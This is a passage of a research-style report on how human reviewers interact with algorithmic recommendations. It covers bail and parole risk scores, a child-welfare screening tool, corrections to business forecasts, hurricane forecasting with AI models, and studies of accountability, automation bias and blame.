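Sentencing has several aims, including punishment, whereas bail in the mid-Atlantic city has only one permitted aim. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk assessment for people convicted of felonies. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

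Part of the reason was that judges tended to depart from the recommendations by being lenient with young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because people generally consider the young less blameworthy. A judge can know that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still think that the younger person deserves the shorter sentence. An analyst who counted only new crimes would call this leniency a forecasting error.

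This is an example of the omitted payoff problem, and it suggests that some comparisons between judges and algorithms exaggerate how badly judges predict. It also limits what a score can contribute to sentencing, because judges are reluctant to act on age, one of the score's most informative inputs. A state that wants judges to follow the score more closely would have to decide openly whether it wants them to punish people more severely for being young.

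In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A trial that ends after a few months would miss such a change. The decline does not show whether judges had found the scores unhelpful or had just returned to old habits, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Overrides look more useful in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia by an economist and an official of the state's supervision department. An algorithm gives each person leaving prison a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 mean standard supervision, 6 to 8 high, and 9 or 10 specialised, but the parole officer can choose another level. Assamidanov and Powell focused on 8,352 people released from 2013 to 2015 whose scores were near a boundary between levels, where small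 differences in risk change the recommendation.

| Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

These raw figures compare different kinds of people. Those who received stricter supervision had fewer past arrests for felonies but more for violence, and had spent longer in prison. Assamidanov and Powell therefore compared officers with different override habits, on the basis that people were assigned to officers by chance. They concluded that stricter overrides reduced new arrests and that lighter ones had no significant effect. If so, the stricter overrides prevented crime and the lighter ones saved staff time.

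Everyone in the study was out of prison and could be arrested, so the selective labels problem does not arise in its usual form. But the supervision decision still affects the outcome. If closer supervision reduces new arrests for almost anyone, an officer who chose people for it at random would also appear to make successful overrides. To establish that officers had useful private information, the study would need to show that closer supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. The results are better evidence for more supervision near the boundaries than for officers' skill at predicting who needs it.

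The finding on lighter overrides also calls for caution, because an effect too small to detect among 941 people may still be worth avoiding, especially if some of the new arrests are for violence.

### A software fault at a child abuse hotline

A mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study more directly whether reviewers notice when a score is wrong. Hotline workers there began using the Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each child, the tool estimates the probability that the county will later place the child outside the home and the probability that someone will report the family again. It converts both to a scale of 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

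The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries sometimes returned a zero instead of the correct count, such as the number of times a family had been in contact with a service. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one, but in some cases it was far from it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been so they could compare families whose displayed scores were the same but whose correct scores differed. For example, two families might both have shown a 10 when one should have had a 17. If workers relied only on the displayed score, they would investigate both families equally often, but if they noticed that something was wrong, they would investigate the family that should have had a 17 more often.

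Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later repeated the analysis with more robust methods in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a paper with almost the same title as the earlier one. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias in the cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close, but workers overrode most of the wrong recommendations. When the score was too low, workers generally avoided closing cases that needed investigation.

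A worker who never looked at the score could also pass this test by investigating the second family more often because its history was worse. But workers' decisions moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so that cannot be the whole explanation. Workers evidently used the score without depending on it entirely.

"Wrong" here also means only that the screen showed a different score from the one the tool should have produced. The correct score may itself have been a poor forecast for that child. Angelova and colleagues point out in an earlier draft that the hotline study cannot quantify how discretion affects accuracy. Workers might have caught most of the faulty scores and still made the county's decisions less accurate overall by overriding sound scores.

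#### Racial disparities

Hotline workers' overrides may also affect how a tool treats different groups. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions in the same county and interviewed workers. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9% with workers deciding, compared with a calculated 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. The workers described looking at the whole situation and allowing for information the algorithm did not have. Fogliato and colleagues also found that workers' decisions produced much smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

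But the county never let the algorithm decide alone, so the 20% figure depends on a rule the researchers had to supply. Fogliato and colleagues compared decisions from before and after the county introduced the tool and found no significant change in disparities. The workers seem to have kept the algorithm from widening the existing gap, but not to have narrowed it.

In Grimon and Mills's trial, by contrast, showing workers a score narrowed racial disparities, so we can't conclude from Allegheny County that algorithms generally make disparities worse and people correct them. A smaller gap in investigations could also mean either that workers left out Black families who did not need investigating or that they left out Black children who were in danger. Hospital injuries, the outcome Grimon and Mills used, would be a better guide to which of these happened.

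### Why the hotline workers did better than the judges

The studies of hotline workers and judges measured different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers responded to faulty scores. Their results are mainly evidence about h, the theory section's term for the share of errors that reviewers reverse. Angelova and colleagues measured the net effect of all overrides, including judges' overrides of correct recommendations.

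Hotline workers and bail judges also face different tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the truth now, from prognostic tasks, where the outcome has not happened yet. A hotline worker deciding whether a score reflects a family's history has a diagnostic task, because the history is on file. A bail judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has a prognostic task, and has to forecast better than a formula fitted to thousands of cases.

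Judges do not always catch faulty recommendations either. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and others of Maryland courts, where staff sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they were more likely to go along with recommendations for violent offences that were mistakenly too low.

Hotline workers also had more information than the mid-Atlantic judges. They had the contents of the call, which the algorithm did not use, and they could open the county's records themselves. A worker who had just heard about a family's earlier contact with the agency would have reason to distrust a surprisingly low score. The judges had a report but usually decided before hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Hearings took less than five minutes, defendants appeared by video link, and judges typically asked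 them nothing, so judges had little chance to collect the private information the court allowed them to use.

Feedback may matter too, though the hotline studies do not show that workers received better feedback than judges. In the mid-Atlantic court, defendants who were arrested again after release generally went before a different judge. Judges therefore saw some frightening failures, mostly from other people's decisions, and seldom learned how their own releases had turned out. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. That would mislead judges unless they also heard about those who did not. A judge who learns that 30 defendants with no telephone missed court might start jailing such people, but would probably reconsider on learning that 270 others with no telephone came to court.

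## Business and weather records: experts who adjust a model's forecast

Companies that plan their stock and weather offices that track storms can measure what experts add far more easily than courts can. They record the model's forecast, the expert's change to it and the outcome, often thousands of times. A hurricane takes the same path whatever the forecast, so weather records don't have the selective labels problem found in court records. Sales records have it only slightly, when a shop orders too little and sells out, because its records may then understate what customers wanted.

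### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is the error before a step in the forecasting process minus the error after it, so a positive number means the step helped. In the table below, the model, planner and sales figures for the first month come from an example in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). The other figures are invented.

| Month | Last month's sales | Model's forecast | Planner's forecast | Actual sales | Value added by planner |
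|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 600 | 650 | 580 | 20 − 70 = −50 |
| 2 | 580 | 595 | 600 | 605 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| 3 | 605 | 600 | 450 | 430 | 170 − 20 = 150 |

The planner reduced the average error by 35 units a month, while the model itself was only 10 units better than repeating last month's sales. The whole net gain came from the third month, when the planner might have heard that a big customer had cancelled. Overriding yes-or-no predictions raises accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right, but when the forecast is a quantity, one large correction can outweigh several bad ones.

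### Planners in four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 product forecasts from a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Experts' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, reports that the three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer adjusted 8% of its weekly forecasts for one group of products and 14% for another. Planners adjusted only 19% of all the forecasts, because the retailer supplied 84% of the data. The 75% share of adjusted forecasts given in Fildes and Goodwin's summary therefore can't describe the whole sample.

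The manufacturers' results depended heavily on the direction of the change:

| Planner's adjustment | Forecasts | Model's average error | Error after adjustment | Moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Downwards | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |

Together, the adjustments cut the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the error would have fallen by more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes. That figure seems to count only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all adjusted forecasts, the reduction would have been about 9 points, still a large improvement for such a crude rule.

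Larger adjustments also moved the forecast in the right direction more often than smaller ones. The figures were 74% and 55% for upward adjustments, and 79% and 63% for downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make a large change only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Many small changes seemed more like a way for planners to show that they were doing their job. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing, for upward adjustments being right less often than downward ones.

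Optimism is probably only part of the reason upward adjustments did worse. Percentage error also weights high forecasts more heavily than low ones. Forecasting 200 when sales are 100 is a 100% error, while forecasting 100 when sales are 200 is only a 50% error. A few very bad upward adjustments also accounted for much of the harm, since the median error after upward changes fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. But neither point explains why planners moved the wrong way more often when they raised a forecast.

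When the retailer's planners raised the model's forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But many of them were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecasting likely sales. This is the same omitted payoff problem that arises in court decisions.

### Limiting the adjustments

Fildes and colleagues found that blocking the smallest half of the adjustments, which might be mostly noise, would have saved time but did not improve accuracy on later data. (The drug company alone spent about 80 working hours a month in forecast review meetings.) A formula that used past cases to set the weight given to each company's adjustments did better. For the manufacturers' upward changes, it cut the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%, though ignoring those changes altogether would have cut it slightly further, to 32.3%.

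These planners were also correcting weak models. The retailer's software was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales, so one might expect people to add less to a better system. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million machine-learning forecasts at a large European retailer and found that planners did not improve accuracy on average. As with the older systems, large upward changes were common and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally better.

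Managers at a car parts retailer overrode a model's advice on which parts to stock in 48% of decisions, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. They made the right decision 53% of the time. In 38% of decisions they overrode the model when they probably should not have, which leaves about 10% in which the override was justified. On these figures, following the model every time would have been right in about 81% of decisions. The researchers did find that discretion helped with new products, which have little sales history, and with parts whose demand was volatile. Discretion hurt when independent store owners, whom managers described as careful with cash and suspicious of the model, wanted to stock less.

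*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023), which used data on about 1,888 products sold by a Chinese online retailer, reached a partly different conclusion. Human involvement helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and least with short-range forecasts when it was high. The two studies may be measuring different things, since one concerns which parts to stock and the other how much of a product will sell. Even so, the rule that people help when things are uncertain is too simple for a company to adopt.

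Whether experts change a forecast or the decision based on it may matter as much as when they intervene. In the *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), merchants at a car parts retailer could override a tool's decisions, and their overrides significantly reduced profit, except on products whose sales were still growing. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele instead let 24 merchants at a spare parts chain change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. The experiment covered 17,476 products, and profit was on average 4.92% higher than with automation alone. Perhaps merchants know things about demand but are worse than an algorithm at turning a forecast into an order, though no experiment has compared the two arrangements directly.

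### Hurricane forecasters and their models

The National Hurricane Center in the United States issues an official forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in its area. Specialists compare many models and predict the storm's track (where its centre will go) and intensity (its maximum wind speed) up to five days ahead.

Before AI models came into use, hurricane specialists did about as well as the best combinations of models and a little better than any single one. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* that over 2023–25 the best individual model for Atlantic tracks had about 5% less skill than the official forecasts. The specialists had a clearer advantage with storms that strengthened suddenly, which they detected more often than the models did. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) reported in *Forecast Verification Report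 2024 Hurricane Season* that official Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024, the last season before AI models entered operations.

Google DeepMind then introduced a model that learns patterns from past weather instead of solving the physical equations of the atmosphere. The table gives average errors in 2025, with the official forecast first and DeepMind's second. Track errors are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

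| Days ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic wind | Eastern Pacific wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 2 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 3 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 4 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 5 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

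At three days, DeepMind's track error in the Atlantic was 18% lower than the specialists', though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead on Atlantic tracks as slight. On wind speed, the specialists matched DeepMind in the Atlantic and beat it at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. The samples are modest, with 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic, many of them for the same few storms. The comparison also leaves out the early storms for which DeepMind's forecasts were unavailable.

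How much value the specialists added depends on the baseline. In three-day forecasts for the Atlantic, their track error was 6 nautical miles lower than that of the centre's own weighted combination of models, but 15 higher than DeepMind's. Yet nobody could have known in June 2025 that DeepMind's new model would turn out best. The European weather centre's AI model shows the danger of trusting a new model too quickly. It also had lower track errors than the official forecasts in 2025, but it had no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

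By 2026 the specialists were using a season's evidence. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, physics-based models disagreed about its path and mostly predicted a weaker storm. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reported that the official forecasts closely followed DeepMind's from the start. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reported that Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle as a Category 2 hurricane, as DeepMind's model had predicted, while conventional models had first predicted a path towards Louisiana.

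The centre will publish its official verification for 2026 after the season. In September, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported unofficial figures from a former branch chief at the centre, which put DeepMind ahead of the official track forecasts in both oceans. Such comparisons are becoming harder to interpret, because if specialists follow the model closely, their errors will resemble its errors, and a near tie will be weak evidence of what they could have done without it.

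Dan Brown, who heads operations at the centre, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists have to judge which ones best fit a storm (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026). But a formula can choose models by their past performance, and the centre's weighted combination already does. Specialists need to recognise when a usually reliable model is about to fail, and AI makes that harder. Two hurricane experts told KJZZ that they don't know why the AI models get a forecast right, and one added that they don't know why the models get one wrong either.

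### What feedback does for judgement

Hurricane specialists made 538 official forecasts for the two oceans in 2025 and learned within five days how each had turned out. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* (2026) page publishes the errors of individual forecasts back to 1970. The centre also measures skill against a simple formula that knows only the storm's recent behaviour and what past storms did:

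skill = 100 × (formula's error − official error) / formula's error.

For two-day Atlantic track forecasts in 2025, the specialists' error was 72% smaller than the baseline formula's (100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6). The baseline helps specialists to separate bad luck from bad judgement. Storms were harder to predict in 2025, when the specialists' Atlantic intensity errors beyond two days were 40% to 50% above the five-year average but the formula's errors had risen even more.

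Specialists also estimate the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm. Their two-day probabilities are generally well calibrated, unlike those of the NATO officials in Friedman's survey, who were overconfident. Their seven-day probabilities have been too low across most of the range for three years, in both oceans. Experts can therefore keep a bias even when they learn the outcomes every week and describe the bias in their own annual reports.

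Demand planners get quick feedback too, but many learn little from it. Fildes and Goodwin (2021), in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, followed a drug company for fifteen years. Its managers believed they were making full use of their forecasting software, but for years they replaced most of its forecasts with their own, which were often less accurate. Only 51.3% of their adjustments based on market information improved accuracy, according to SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), which draws on an earlier version of the study. The company received sales figures every month, but such figures help only if someone compares them with both the software's forecasts and the managers' forecasts. In a survey cited by Fildes and Goodwin, only 44% of company forecasters said they checked whether their adjustments had helped.

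McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, analysed about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was switching to an AI system, and ran two laboratory experiments. People made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, but they reacted more strongly to an error when they thought AI had made it. Feedback about the model can therefore mislead people as well as teach them.

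Hurricane specialists also differ from planners in training, data and incentives, so the contrast does not prove that public scoring made them better. Still, scoring seems to be the easiest of these differences for a company to copy.

### Rare and slow risks

An intelligence analyst who forecasts wars can check the forecasts against public outcomes, but there are very few of them. Suppose the analyst gives each of 20 tense borders a 5% chance of war every year, and the true chance is 10%. Detecting that error reliably would take about 185 independent cases, or more than nine years of forecasts. In practice it would take longer, because the same borders stay tense from year to year and so the cases aren't independent.

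A child protection worker has the opposite difficulty. Hundreds of reports may come in each year, but abuse can stay hidden, and the selective labels problem obscures many other outcomes. Seeing more cases won't fix that, and may even make workers more confident without making them more accurate.

Some of the weather office's practices would still be useful. An agency can record the worker's own estimate and reason before a decision, then pool the records of many workers and check them against outcomes it does not control, such as hospital injuries. An intelligence service can score analysts on questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a government will call up its reserves this month. Geopolitical tournaments already work this way. But an analyst who is good at predicting mobilisations may not be good at predicting wars, and there may always be too few wars to test this.

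## Evidence on accountability and blame

Hurricane specialists answer for hundreds of scored forecasts a year, while a bail judge may answer publicly for only one decision, a release that ends in a murder. There is little reason to expect these two kinds of accountability to affect judgement in the same way. Whether having to answer for a forecast improves judgement is a separate question from whom others blame when the forecast fails. The two are connected because a reviewer who expects blame for one kind of mistake will try to avoid it, even if that means making more of the other kind.

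### Answering for the method or the result

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter written for American intelligence agencies, distinguishes process accountability, where analysts answer for how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, where they answer for whether it was right. The agencies leaned towards process accountability at the time. Under their 2007 standards, analysts were to describe how reliable their sources were, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The standards also included accuracy, with the caveat that it can be hard to establish.

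The main argument for judging analysts by their process rather than their results is that results depend partly on luck. An analyst who gives a coup a 10% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if the coup happens. People who fear punishment for bad luck may stay close to the consensus or keep defending an earlier forecast as right but premature. They may also manipulate the measure used to judge them. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance, which cost the firm money. An analyst could similarly raise an accuracy score by answering more easy questions. Some good forecasts also look wrong because people acted on them, as when a warning leads a government to prevent an attack.

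Process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. Managers who dislike a dissenting forecast can also call its method deficient, and the dissenter has no defence unless someone later checks who was right. Tetlock and Mellers suggest testing mixtures of process and outcome accountability. Some banks already use such a mixture, letting traders earn a great deal within set risk limits and firing those who make money by breaking the limits.

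Either standard may change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Suppose an analyst identifies 77% of the countries that are secretly building nuclear weapons and wrongly accuses 23% of those that aren't. After a public scandal over a missed programme, the analyst starts accusing countries on weaker evidence. In the signal detection model from the theory section, an analyst whose skill hasn't changed would then identify 93% of the real programmes but wrongly accuse 50% of the innocent countries. An inquiry that counted only missed programmes would report an improvement because it would leave out the additional false accusations.

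### Accountability and automated advice

Much of the early research on automation bias used a simple flight simulator. In the first study in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unmentioned events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. (Over all 100 events, the students with the aid still did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84.)

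Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability reduces such errors, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who expected to have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?*, 52 students used an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes than those with the more reliable one, but only when they were not held accountable.

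The result did not clearly hold for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots may also already feel so responsible for the aircraft that an experimenter's instruction makes no difference, and judges and social workers may feel similarly responsible for their decisions.

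In all three experiments, people could avoid the errors by looking at another instrument or looking harder at the screen, and accountability can plausibly make them do so. More effort will help a judge reviewing a risk score only if it turns up private information.

### Ten months of forecasting

The closest test for forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project's fourth tournament year. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned volunteers to be accountable for their process, their results or both equally. The whole experiment had 1,850 participants, who over ten months could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. The three groups received the same training in methods that had improved forecasts in earlier years.

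Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the past, such as updating often and citing sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the written explanations without seeing the probabilities. The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast. Chang and colleagues used a version that runs from 0 to 2, so the figures here are halved to match the rest of the report.

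| Accountable for | Brier score of group average | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.140 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.150 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The groups accountable for results, or for both results and process, were significantly more accurate than the group accountable only for process. The gap between the results and process groups was small at first and grew over the season, which suggests that people accountable for results were learning something the guidelines did not contain. Individual forecasters in those two groups differed much less, by about 0.009. Process accountability may have made people's forecasts more alike, so that their errors cancelled less when averaged. That would explain why the gap was larger between the groups' averages than between individuals.

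Process accountability did produce more persuasive explanations. About 85% of readers' updates were improvements, whichever group wrote the explanation. An agency whose analysts need to learn from one another might therefore accept slightly worse forecasts in return for better explanations, or ask for both and lose little.

Feedback could account for part of the difference. The results group received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the process group learned how questions turned out but did not get a detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. A comparison group with no accountability had an average forecast score of 0.205. The large gap between this group and the other two is weak evidence about the effect of accountability, because Chang and colleagues recruited the comparison group separately and gave it neither the training nor the feedback.

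Outcome accountability in this experiment was also very different from the accountability a judge faces. The forecasters answered for their average performance over dozens of questions, and a false alarm counted as much as a miss.

### When accountability backfires

In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always changes how people decide, but not always for the better. Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know the audience's view find it easiest to adopt it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right. An investigation that starts after a child has died is therefore likely to lead the caseworker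 to defend earlier decisions rather than examine them, though it may be necessary for other reasons.

The two standards also lead people to make different errors. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, gave people a prediction task with useful but imperfect rules. Process accountability made them follow the rules too closely, and outcome accountability made them depart from the rules too often. For someone reviewing an algorithm, the equivalent errors would be accepting bad scores and overriding good ones.

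Accountability also does not help much where there is little to learn. Bail decisions are often both politically charged and governed largely by chance. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), Chang's doctoral dissertation, found that accountability generally did not improve judgement on tasks with either feature, and sometimes made it worse.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Such a brief change is hard to explain as better forecasting. The judges seem to have been avoiding releases that an opponent could use in a campaign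 advertisement.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the nearest human absorbs the blame, this protects the system and the companies behind it instead.

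One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators had no direct indication of whether the valve had closed. A light in the control room had gone out, but that meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and they received much of the blame. They did make a mistake, but the designers had given them an indicator that was easy to misread.

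Green argues that human oversight shifts responsibility onto front-line staff, and Elish makes a similar argument. But Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how often it occurs. Operators are sometimes careless, so always blaming the designer would be no fairer than always blaming the operator.

Reviewers may not feel the responsibility that others assign to them. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids, especially military ones, can weaken users' sense of moral responsibility for what happens. A reviewer could then be less careful than someone working alone and still take all the blame.

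### What mock jurors decide

Experiments with mock jurors measure blame more systematically. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge radiologists in invented lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers varied only what jurors heard about AI.

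In the brain case, 56% of jurors sided against the radiologist when nobody mentioned AI. When an AI system had flagged the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. When the AI had missed it too, 50% did, but chance could explain the difference from 56%. Jurors thus clearly penalized the radiologist for rejecting correct advice, but gave little or no leniency for agreeing with wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the penalty was smaller when jurors were told how often the AI made mistakes. That makes sense, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning from a system that often raises false alarms may be acting reasonably.

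The order of work also matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people a similar brain case, in which the AI had again flagged the bleeding and the radiologist had again missed it. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already on screen, 75% of jurors sided with the patient. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors were giving credit for the process, since the patient's injury was the same in both versions and the second radiologist had been wrong twice.

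This gives hospitals a legal reason to have readers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, in addition to the possible gain in accuracy seen in the laboratory experiments. But AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality. A second reading also takes time, and a hospital could adopt it as a legal precaution without anyone reading more carefully.

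AI advice about treatment can conflict with normal medical practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors gained no similar protection from rejecting a recommendation for an unusual dose.

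These experiments measured individuals' reactions to short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Participants in the radiology experiments judged only the radiologist, so the results do not show whether jurors would have preferred to blame the hospital or the AI's developer. A proper test of Elish's idea would need to measure that. The radiology experiments also covered only missed abnormalities. A radiologist who follows a false alarm and sends a healthy patient for a biopsy harms that patient too, but is much less likely to be sued. This lower risk, combined with the penalty for rejecting correct warnings, gives radiologists a good reason to accept warnings they think are wrong.

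### Lenient recommendations in Kentucky

American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the blame they fear is political. Kentucky's bail reform shows how a recommendation can change that blame. Starting in March 2011, officials there scored defendants on a scale of 0 to 24 and told the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the same scoring but recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which meant a score of 13 or less.

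After a law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, such releases rose by about 50% for them compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright reasoned that the recommendation should have changed nothing if it only conveyed information, since judges could already hear the risk level.

Part of that rise occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not, and found that judges appeared to have used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by a relative 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off (20 lenient decisions in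 100 would become 26 to 28). Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom judges could recognise as low-risk without a score.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?* Departing from a risk assessment can also increase blame. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

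The data show that the recommendation changed judges' decisions, but not why. Judges may have followed it because they respect the legislature, or because they took it as a sign of what other officials considered normal. They are less likely to have followed it to save effort, since a judge could override it by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the official on the phone. In an earlier study of the same law, Megan Stevenson found that its effect on bail faded as judges returned to old habits. A desire to avoid blame does not easily explain this fading by itself, because the law would have protected judges from blame as much in the third year as in the first.

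### A judge who knows better and complies

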